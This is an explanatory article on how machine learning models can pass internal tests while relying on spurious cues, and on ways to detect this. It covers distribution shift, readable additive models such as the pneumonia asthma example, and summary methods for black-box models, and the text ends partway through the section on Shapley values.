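# Checking a machine learning model for spurious rules and poor transfer between regions before release

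## How a model can pass its tests and still rely on the wrong rule

A machine learning model is a program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer. Each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray or a row of patient measurements, with the right answer, called a label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Features are the properties of an input that the model can use, such as a blood pressure or the texture of a patch of pixels.

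A large enough model can memorise its training examples, so matching them well proves little. Developers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training. They use some of that part, the validation set, to choose between versions of the model, and keep the rest, the test set, for a final score. This is an internal test, because the cases are new but come from the same regions as the training data. "Region" here means any place or site whose data may differ from data elsewhere, such as a hospital, city, country or landscape. A held-out-region test uses cases from a region that contributed no training data, and a model transfers if it performs as well there as on the internal test.

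Scores usually come as accuracy, the share of right answers, or as AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking.

Random splitting catches memorisation, as long as all of a patient's records stay on the same side of the split. It cannot catch a rule that holds throughout the data set but fails outside it, because shuffling puts the quirks of the data collection into the training and test sets in about the same proportion. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe how accuracy then stays high through model selection and final testing but can drop sharply in a new environment.

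### Spurious cues and why models use them

A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no sound bearing on the task, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. A spurious rule is a model's learned use of such a cue, or of a pattern that misleads in the intended use. Researchers also call this a shortcut, or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when it could not.

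Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a feature. Their running example is a model that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear against water more often in nature as well as in the data set, so the correlation between background and label is "world-induced". If only the waterbird photographs happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would be "sampling-induced", a product of how someone gathered the pictures. The origin affects what a later test can reveal, because another photographer's collection will probably lack the signature but will still show most ducks on water.

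Which features count as relevant in this definition depends on what the user wants, and no algorithm can determine that from the data. For someone sorting the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction.

Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons why a model would use a spurious feature when a relevant one is available. The training task does not specify how to reach the answer. The algorithm gets only images and labels, so any rule that fits them will do. Training also tends to find simple patterns before complicated ones, and a patch of blue is simpler than the shape of a beak. Sometimes the spurious feature is the better predictor in the available data because it is less noisy than the relevant one.

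### A worked example

Suppose a hospital in region A wants a model that detects a disease on X-rays, and half of its patients have the disease. The model can use two features. One is a real sign in the lung, which agrees with the label in 80% of cases. The other is a small tag in the corner of the image, which agrees with the label in 95% of cases because technicians attach it mostly on the ward where the sick patients are. At a hospital in region B, the sign still agrees with the label in 80% of cases, but the tag agrees in only 50% because technicians there use it regardless of ward.

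| Model | Internal test in A | Test in B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the sign | 80% | 80% |
| Uses the tag | 95% | 50% |

A developer who has only the results for A will release the tag model, which does no better than chance in B.

With these numbers, a model with access to both features would rely on the tag alone, so having the sign would not reduce its loss of accuracy in B. If the sign and the tag err independently, and equally often for sick and healthy patients, then out of 1,000 test cases in A, both features are right in 760, only the tag in 190, only the sign in 40, and neither in 10. When the two disagree, the tag is right 190 times out of 230, so the most accurate possible rule in A follows the tag every time. Better training on the same data would only bring the model closer to that rule. Switching to AUC does not help either. Under the same assumptions, the tag model has an AUC of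 0.95 in A and 0.50 in B, while the sign model has 0.80 in both.

The internal test does contain evidence of the problem, in the 50 of its 1,000 cases where the tag points to the wrong answer. The tag model gets all 50 wrong, while the sign model gets 40 right. But those cases make up only 5% of the average score, and nobody would score them separately without already suspecting the tag.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses nearly the same design, with shape as the real sign and colour as the cue. Colour agreed with the label in 98% of training cases, and the test data reversed that relation. An ordinarily trained model scored about 99% in training and 14% on the test, while a predictor restricted to shape scored about 85% on both. The ordinary model's test score is well below chance because colour now indicates the wrong label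 in most cases, whereas the tag in region B is uninformative.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a version of this experiment with photographs of trucks and buses. Strengthening the link between trucks and the colour white from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy on trucks by 4.2% in the biased set-up but cut the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set by 21%. Both experiments plant the cue on purpose, so they show how large the reversal can be but provide little evidence of how often it happens by accident.

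### Three ways in which regions differ

The tag example shows only one kind of change between regions. Real regions differ in other ways too, and the kind of change largely determines whether the damage can be repaired. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary, with X for the inputs and Y for the label.

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. This is called covariate shift. For example, a hospital might train a model on younger patients and then use it on older ones, while a given set of measurements still means the same thing for any patient. The model can still do badly on the older patients because it was trained on few examples like them.

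Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while the way each condition shows up in the data, P(X|Y), stays the same. In the lung sign example, suppose the sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in both regions, but half the patients in A are sick and only a tenth in B. A patient with the sign then has an 80% chance of having the disease in A, but only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, in B. A model trained in A still ranks patients in B as well as before, because AUC does not depend on how many are sick, but the probabilities it outputs are far too high. A team that knows the disease rate in B can correct them with simple arithmetic.

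The tag is an example of concept shift rather than either of these, because the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changed in B. Butler and colleagues also list a separate type of shift in which the same disease looks different in the data, for instance because the imaging equipment differs. For a model that predicts the label from the input, this too will usually change P(Y|X).

According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting the data or statistically aligning the two data sets can often partly correct a shift in inputs or label rates, because some part of the process stays stable. Neither method guarantees any correction when the relation between inputs and labels changes (concept shift). *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found concept shift to be the main contributor to lost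 performance across a wide range of real shifts.

Butler and colleagues think joint shifts, in which several types of shift occur at once, are more common than not in healthcare. They also point out that a change in P(Y|X) looks the same statistically whether the disease process differs, a hidden common cause has shifted, or the hospital selects its patients differently, and that each calls for a different remedy.

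### A spurious rule is one fault and poor transfer is another

In the tag example, the spurious rule also fails to transfer, so it is easy to treat the two faults as one, as much of the research literature does. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how 287 papers used the word "spurious". In 126 papers, it described a correlation that does not generalise to unseen data, and in 104, one that is not relevant to the task; a paper could count under both. Only 12 used a causal definition. A rule can transfer and still be irrelevant to the task. The first definition would not count such a rule as spurious, and a team that checks only transfer will miss it.

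Bell and Wang give the example of night-time brightness, which correlates with the tides because the phase of the moon drives both. Statisticians would call the correlation spurious because brightness has no effect on the sea. A model that predicted tides from brightness might still do reasonably well, because the correlation has a stable physical cause, but it would go wrong once something like cloud or street lighting changed the brightness without changing the tide.

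The opposite case is a sound rule that fails to transfer. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that reads patients' vital signs, as a doctor would want. At a second hospital, different monitoring equipment produces different numbers for the same patient, and the model loses its accuracy. Reweighting the data does not help. The remedy in their example is to calibrate the measurements, which a search for suspicious cues would not reveal.

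| Rule | Transfer | Example | Held-out-region test | Expert review of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | Lung sign in A and B | Passes | Passes |
| Sound | Poor | Vital signs from different monitors | Fails | Passes |
| Spurious | Good | Tides predicted from moonlight | Passes | Fails |
| Spurious | Poor | Tag in A and B | Fails | Fails |

The two checks disagree in the middle rows, which is why it is worth running both. A spurious rule can transfer between regions and still do harm. For example, a model can rank pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals already treat them intensively.

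Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that new data reveal reliance on a spurious cue only if the cue's relation to the label shifts in a way that harms the model. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited appear to lack such a shift. In the example, the tag model would have scored 95% in both places if the technicians in B had used tags the way those in A do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had found in *Accuracy on the Line* that across many models, and on data that included satellite and wildlife images, a better internal score went with a better score on shifted data. Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious cues are uncommon in practice, a reading that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues dispute.

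Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that relied on the chest tube as a cue for collapsed lung, though doctors insert the tube after diagnosis. Other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so their archives may contain the same cue and give the model a good score. But the model would miss the untreated patients who need it.

Even where the cue does shift, an average over the whole region can hide a model's failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across models, internal accuracy (on the four collections) and external accuracy (on the whole fifth collection) had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the fifth collection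 for a subset where this correlation was as negative as possible. They found one of 55,000 images, about 77% of the collection, with a correlation of −0.60. On those images, models with better internal scores tended to do worse. Such a search will tend to find some bad subsets, so the size of the effect should be treated with caution. But the researchers chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation.

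### Explaining a case and explaining a model

When test scores cannot show which rule a model uses, more direct methods are needed. Steinmann and colleagues sort these methods into four families. Some use the training process itself, assuming that shortcuts are easy to learn and that at least a few examples lack them. Perturbation methods change the input, for instance by adding or removing a suspected artefact, and measure how the output changes; they generally need an expert who knows what to change. Explanation methods show what the model relies on and leave a person to judge it. Causal methods estimate what actually affects the label, which requires either knowing how the data arose or having data from several environments.

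Case-level and model-level explanations are easy to confuse. A case-level (local) explanation describes why a model gave one output for one input. It may be a heatmap over an X-ray, or the smallest change to the image that would flip the answer. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A model-level (global) explanation describes what the model does over all its inputs.

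Case-level explanations are vivid and easy to produce, so a review team may be inclined to stop after twenty and miss a spurious rule that affects only some cases. Delzer and Bender mention an image model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner. When a horse picture has no tag, the model has to use something else, and the explanation for that picture may look entirely reasonable. If a spurious rule affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 20 has about a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of including none of them. A team would need 149 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one, and would still have to notice what was odd about it. Model-level explanations cover all the inputs, but they usually work with averages, so a cue that matters in 2% of cases can rank near the bottom of a list of important features.

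Climate scientists have been asking for longer why complicated models give the answers they do. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model did on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how inputs relate to outputs and whether that relation makes sense. Most explanation methods, including LIME, provide no more than this. Component-level understanding is being able to identify a part of the model as the cause of its behavior.

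Their example of the component level is a set of 1990s climate models that implied ocean heat in the Southern Hemisphere flowed north, the wrong direction. Researchers suspected the cloud component of the models. They replaced its output with observations of how clouds affect radiation and recalculated, and the heat then flowed towards the pole, as it should. An input–output account could have shown that the heat transport was wrong and what it varied with, but it would not have singled out the cloud component.

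O'Loughlin and colleagues warn that an input–output explanation can be plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Different explanation methods can also contradict each other on the same model. In one set of interviews they cite, 84% of practitioners said they ran into this in their daily work.

They also describe three neural networks that imitate atmospheric convection. One had no physical constraints, one was penalized in training for violating conservation laws, and one had layers that enforced those laws exactly. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate that the training data covered, but both of the others beat it in a climate 4°C warmer. Anyone choosing by an internal test would have picked the wrong network here too. The special layers were not strictly necessary for better accuracy in the warmer climate, since the penalty also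 achieved it, but they let the researchers trace the network's more accurate energy predictions to a particular layer.

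## Reading the rules of a transparent model

Some models consist entirely of parts that a person can inspect, so a reviewer can look for a spurious rule in the model itself instead of inferring it from the outputs. The simplest example is a rule list, a series of if-then statements that raise or lower the prediction. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) describes a program that finds such statements automatically. In records of patients with a liver disease, the program picked out those with a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of these 62 patients, 58.1% were in the most advanced stage, compared with 35.0% of all patients in the records. A liver specialist can quickly judge such a rule, and a developer can delete it without changing the others.

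But a threshold discards information. This rule treats a bilirubin level of 6 like a level of 20, and a level of 5.9 like a normal one. A generalized additive model keeps the separate parts but replaces the thresholds with curves.

### From rules to curves

The version with pairwise terms has the formula

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". On the right, b₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve showing how many points feature xⱼ adds or subtracts at each of its values. The last sum holds the pairwise terms, which capture effects that depend on two features together. A reviewer can view each pairwise term as a heat map. Without that sum, the model is the classic additive model from the 1980s.

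*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia model with a baseline score of roughly −2.2, which corresponds to about one patient in ten dying. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the score, the total is about −0.85, or a 30% risk of death.

Older software usually drew the curves as splines, which are always smooth. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds them from small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released it as free software in *InterpretML* (2019). *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the steps. Training starts from a constant, the log-odds of "yes" in the training data. The algorithm uses one feature to fit a tiny tree, with at most three end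 points, to the remaining errors. It adds 1% of the tree's output to the model, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature. This cycle runs for up to 5,000 rounds, or until the score on the validation set stops improving. Because each tree uses a single feature, the trees for that feature add up to one step-shaped curve.

The algorithm then tries a small tree for every pair of features on the remaining errors, keeps the most promising pairs and fits them by cycling through them in the same way. Finally, it shifts each term so that its average over the training data is zero, and moves the difference into the baseline. The algorithm takes the features in turn because always picking the most helpful one could give all the credit to one of two correlated features and make the other look irrelevant.

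The finished curve is a look-up table, and a prediction takes only look-ups and addition. Additive models are therefore close to rules, and *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how to convert an additive model with few steps into a decision tree with at most one level per feature. Because the curves are the model itself, they show exactly how it behaves, whereas a surrogate model only imitates a black box and can differ from it.

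### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's data sets, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard linear method. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

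The reason was a rule learned by a less accurate rule-learning program, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. As Caruana and colleagues explain, the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk. A model that recommended sending them home would have deprived them of the treatment that made their predicted risk low.

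The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma rule. They could have corrected this, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

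Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on one of the project's data sets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. (The neural networks' 0.86 is not comparable because it came from the other data set.) One of the model's 56 terms was for asthma, and it lowered the predicted risk. A developer could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected the same cause as for asthma.

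A test at another hospital would not have revealed the asthma rule if that hospital treated asthmatic patients the same way. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. The model learns to predict 5% for asthmatic patients. At the second hospital 5% of them also die, so the prediction matches the death rate and the AUC does not fall. A corrected model that predicted 20% would score worse at both hospitals. The problem is the label, which records deaths under the usual treatment, while the decision depends on how many patients would die without it.

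Adding more hospitals does not help if they share the practice. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states, and that the pattern remained when researchers pooled them.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The project in the 1990s had to choose between an accurate model and one it could read. On tables of measurements, choosing a readable model now sacrifices much less accuracy. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained four kinds of model on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency after six months. The two readable models, an EBM and logistic regression, both had an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.792 for boosted trees and 0.791 for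 a neural network.

Zhao and Welsch compared methods on nine data sets, with 1,000 random splits of each. They ran the EBM without pairwise terms, which is its most readable form. The table shows results for four of the nine data sets. XGBoost, in the last column, is a popular boosted-tree method that can combine several features in each tree.

| Data set | Measure | Linear model | EBM without pairs | Random forest | XGBoost |
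|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | AUC | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| German credit | AUC | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Adult income | AUC | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| California house prices | Share of variance explained | 0.591 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.838 |

On all six classification tasks, the EBM scored 0.001 to 0.023 below XGBoost. The gap was wider for house prices, probably in part because location affects price and a model without pairwise terms has to treat latitude and longitude separately. Adding pairwise terms does not always close the gap. In the earthquake study by Hsiao and colleagues, an EBM with all ten possible pairs reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for XGBoost.

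These are all internal tests, so the accuracy lost by using a readable model may differ in another region. They also leave out raw images, sound and text, where single features mean little. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, had to turn satellite pictures of storm clouds into numbers, such as measures of cloud texture, before they could use an EBM. Their final model was less accurate than more complex ones.

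### Reviewing the terms

Reviewers start with the finished model and the distribution of the training data, and list the terms to question. Caruana and colleagues advise showing a small model, with fewer than about 50 terms, in the order that experts are used to. For a larger model, they suggest sorting the terms by importance. They measure this by how much the AUC drops without the term, how well the term predicts alone, or the most it can add to or subtract from any patient's score, and they found no single measure best. The maximum effect on a patient's score is the most useful measure for finding spurious cues that affect few cases, because it does not average over patients.

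The reviewer then checks whether each curve moves in the expected direction. Hsiao and colleagues trained their model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict lateral spreading, in which the ground slides sideways. Groundwater close to the surface should make spreading more likely, but the model lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep. It also lowered the risk for very strong shaking. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies EBMs to genetic sequences, recommends finding each place where a curve changes and counting the cases that support the change. For the groundwater curve, there were 21 such training sites, and only two had spread. Something the model had no data on, such as soil type, had probably kept the others in place.

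Pairwise terms need the same scrutiny. The most important term in the Christchurch model was the combination of elevation and shaking, although nobody could clearly explain the physical effect of elevation. Hsiao and colleagues think elevation may be a proxy for distance from the river or for soil type. If so, the term describes the layout of Christchurch, and there is little reason to expect it to work in another city.

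Jumps at round numbers often come from people's decisions. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care. As blood pressure rose, the predicted risk dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. If they are right, the dips reflect the effect of treatment, as the asthma rule does, but on a smaller scale.

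Values that stand for missing data also show up in a model's curves. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, because nobody recorded a rate that seemed normal. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found no patients with a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model filled that gap from the abnormal rates on either side, so it adds 0.22 points for a normal heart rate and subtracts 0.04 for a zero. This does no harm at a hospital that also leaves normal rates blank, but at one that records them, the model overstates the odds of death for a patient with a normal pulse by about 30%. A reviewer can predict this transfer failure from the curve, without data from the second hospital.

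A subtler problem arises when a data team fills in missing values with the average. The intensive care data include a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, which staff often skip for patients who are clearly breathing well. About 60% of patients had no value and were assigned the average, which Chang and colleagues give as 332 and Chen and colleagues as 323.6. The EBM's curve drops sharply there, so the model predicts a much lower risk for a patient whose measured value is about 330 than for one at 300 or 360. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that looks for unusually sharp spikes and checks whether they fall on a feature's average. It flagged 4 of 13 features, including one whose spike was too small to notice by eye.

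The curve alone cannot show why a pattern is there, so a domain expert still has to work out what could produce it and whether that cause will also be present where the model will be used. The asthma pattern looks like an error to anyone who knows medicine, but explaining it requires knowing how hospitals handle patients with asthma.

The procedure is also harder to apply to large models. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms. It was just as transparent in principle, but they did not try to examine all of it. They looked at the six largest terms for each of three patients, which again explains only individual cases.

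### Equally accurate models can disagree

Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on the COMPAS data, which describe 6,172 defendants in Florida and whether they reoffended. A spline model had an AUC of 0.743, and its curve for race showed a strong effect. An EBM modified to update the most helpful feature at each step, instead of cycling through the features, had an AUC of 0.745 and showed almost no effect of race. The models also differed on length of stay, which had no effect in one model but steeply increased predicted risk in the spline model. The models were too similar in accuracy to choose between them on that basis.

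Each set of curves correctly describes its own model, but the sets differ in the patterns they show in the data, because correlated features let models make similar predictions while relying on different features. A flat curve for race therefore does not mean that predictions are unrelated to race. The modified EBM is sparse, meaning that it puts most of its weight on a few features, and these can act as proxies for race. A reviewer who reads one term at a time and finds no effect for "race" or "hospital" could wrongly clear the model for release.

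Sparse models can also do worse for small groups. On census income data, the sparse EBM's prediction error was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

Smooth models can miss abrupt changes in risk. The spline model could not represent the sudden drop at 332, so it bent its curve over the whole range from 300 to 600 and underestimated patients' risk there. It also missed the blood pressure dips. Tree-based models can show abrupt changes that don't exist. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, these models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. This weakens the case that the dips in the real data reflect treatment thresholds, but doesn't rule that explanation out.

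Chang and colleagues compared several methods and recommend the tree-based ones that spread weight over many features. Fitting a spline model to the same data as well is an easy precaution. If a feature matters or a jump appears in only one of the two models, the reviewer knows to examine it more closely.

### What editing a term can break

Editing an EBM means changing numbers in a look-up table. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, this needs no retraining, so the other terms stay the same. The change is therefore easy to control, but the rest of the model doesn't adjust to it.

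Hsiao and colleagues redrew their curves for groundwater, shaking and distance from the river to fit the physics. They also had to correct the pairwise terms. At one site close to the river, the term combining distance and shaking had contributed −3.7 points, enough to outweigh any repair to the single curves. After the edits, accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edited model corrected 56 of the original's mistakes on the test sites and made 109 new ones, mostly false alarms. One false alarm was at the site by the river, where the original model had correctly predicted no spreading, but for a physically wrong reason.

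It is hard to say whether this was a good trade. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so relying on the same accidental patterns improved the test results. A physically sound model might do better in another city, but only data from another city could show that. The loss may also mean that the old curves were compensating for missing information about soil, and that the edit removed this compensation without replacing it.

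A spurious rule can persist through correlated features after its own term is deleted. The pneumonia data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and patients with asthma often have one or the other. Deleting the asthma term leaves whatever part of the pattern is already in the terms for those two conditions. Retraining without the asthma feature could be worse, because those terms could then absorb the rest of the pattern.

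A team that redraws a term has to decide how high to draw it. The data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care, so the team has to take the value from medical knowledge or another study. Deleting a term leaves the average score unchanged because each term averages zero, but changing the asthma term from negative to positive raises the average, so the team also has to check the predicted probabilities again.

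Some faults can't be fixed by editing a curve. On the oxygen curve, the point at 332 includes both healthy patients with no measurement and sick patients who actually measured 332, and Chen and colleagues note that no single value of the curve there can be right for both groups. The remedy is to give missing data its own code and retrain the model.

### Language models as reviewers

Reading dozens of curves is slow, and people now use language models for this kind of work. Lengerich and colleagues gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model one at a time, as lists of numbers, and asked it to rank what was surprising. It flagged that predicted risk fell at extremely high heart rates and that some albumin levels were negative, which is impossible. But asthma was not among the six features it ranked as most surprising. The older GPT-3.5 listed surprises in a pneumonia model even when the researchers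 had not given it a model.

Current models are far more capable. Liu and Yang took eight models trained on the stroke data and made 24 copies, each with one deliberate flaw: a predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients, a risk factor with its direction reversed, or a sudden step. GPT-6 Astra had no access to the models' internals but could run any inputs through them. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically within about 16 minutes, and ranked it first in 68 of those. All three misses involved the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. However, the instructions had named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple program written to find those kinds caught all 24.

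GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 22.5 problems per EBM, against 1.5 per logistic regression. Of the reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described steps that were real but tiny, which any curve made from trees will have, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Liu and Yang suggest letting the language model propose problems and having a program check each one against the model under review before a person reads it.

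They also tested 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had found in the unaltered models, to see whether they held for patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. A check like this removes noise well, but the asthma rule would have passed it, because later patients with asthma would have gone to intensive care too.

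## Summarising a black box and comparing regions

Many models have no terms or shape functions for a reviewer to inspect. A random forest averages hundreds of decision trees, and a neural network may combine its inputs through millions of weights. A reviewer can still change the inputs of such a model, run it again and record how the outputs change. Several methods combine many of these runs into an explanation of the whole model. They work best on tabular data, where each feature, such as age or rainfall, has its own meaning.

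### Shuffling one feature at a time

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on a feature. The reviewer takes a labelled test set, shuffles the values of feature j among the cases and leaves everything else in place. The feature keeps the same range of values but loses its connection with the label and with the other features. Its importance is the resulting increase in error:

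Iⱼ = error(f, data with column j shuffled) − error(f, original data)

Repeating the shuffle several times and averaging reduces the effect of chance.

The X-ray model that relies on a hospital tag is wrong in 5% of cases in region A. After shuffling, the tag agrees with the label only half the time and the error rises to 50%, so the tag's importance is 45 percentage points. The lung sign has an importance of zero because the model ignores it. A reviewer can identify the spurious cue by seeing "corner tag" at the top of the list.

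In region B, the same calculation gives the tag an importance of zero, because the model is already wrong half the time there and shuffling the tag makes it no worse. Permutation importance measures how much a feature helps the model on a particular data set, so a feature can score zero even when the model relies on it entirely.

If two features carry nearly the same information, the model may still do well after a reviewer shuffles one of them, so both can look unimportant. Shuffling the two together avoids this. Shuffling correlated features also creates combinations that don't exist, such as a four-year-old who is 180 cm tall, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

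### Curves for a model that has none

An importance score has no direction, so it can't show whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Partial dependence provides a curve. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, gives the formula for the value of the curve at v as

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

For age, the reviewer sets every patient's age to 40, averages the N predictions, and repeats this for other ages. The procedure needs no labels.

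The weakness is again the impossible combinations. Britton gives the example of health records, where the calculation would include predictions for children as tall as the tallest adult. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a complication from age and height, and the data contain equal numbers of short children, medium-height teenagers and tall adults, with no other combinations. The model's predictions are:

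| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 10% (in the data) | 12% | 14% |
| Teenager | 18% | 20% (in the data) | 22% |
| Adult | 86% | 28% | 30% (in the data) |

The data contain no short adults, so training did not correct the model's 86% for that cell, and no test case will reveal that it is wrong. Partial dependence still includes the 86% when it averages each row, which gives 12% for children, 20% for teenagers and 48% for adults. A reviewer would conclude that risk jumps in adulthood, although the model gives every adult in the data a risk of 30%.

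Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu proposed as an alternative, avoid most of this by making only small changes to real cases. The reviewer divides the range of feature j into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For the nₖ cases in interval k, the reviewer moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up the changes gives the curve:

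ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with feature j set to zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j set to zₖ₋₁)] − c

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, the inner sum runs over the cases in interval k, and the constant c makes the curve average zero. In the example, the step from child to teenager uses only the medium-height teenagers and is 20 − 12 = 8 points. The step from teenager to adult uses only the tall adults and is 30 − 22 = 8 points, and neither step uses the 86%. But each step depends only on the cases near it, so the curve is noisy where data are sparse.

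### When an average hides two groups

Both kinds of curve are averages, and opposite effects can cancel out. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the toy model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₂ is +1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half, and X₁ averages zero. If X₂ = 1, each unit of X₁ raises the output by 3. If X₂ = −1, it lowers the output by 3. The partial dependence curve for X₁ is completely flat. If X₂ stood for two hospitals, a reviewer could look at the flat curve and clear a feature that the model uses in opposite ways in the two places.

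Permutation importance would give a warning here. If the labels equal the model's outputs, shuffling X₁ raises the mean squared error by 18, compared with 16 for X₄ and 2 for X₃. A feature with high importance and a flat curve almost always has opposite effects in different groups. Individual conditional expectation curves make the groups visible by showing one curve per case instead of only the average, but with thousands of cases the curves tend to obscure each other.

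GRANITE finds the groups automatically by splitting the data on one feature at a time, like a decision tree. It chooses the split that brings the individual curves closest to their group's average. Herbinger and colleagues tried it on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, where the overall effect of the hour blended a rush-hour peak on working days with an afternoon peak on other days. For a boosted-tree model, one split reduced the disagreement between individual and average curves to 30% of its original level, and three levels of splits reduced it to 4%. Another version of the method looks for groups within which features are nearly uncorrelated, so that partial dependence becomes trustworthy again.

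A release team may learn more from the feature GRANITE splits the data on than from the curves. If GRANITE splits on a hospital code or scanner type, the model treats patients differently depending on where they come from, and someone should be able to explain why. The method works less well when an effect changes gradually, because it needs many groups. The groups are also subsets of the feature values and may not match any real places.

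### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Start with the average prediction over some reference data, then reveal the case's features one at a time and credit each feature with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

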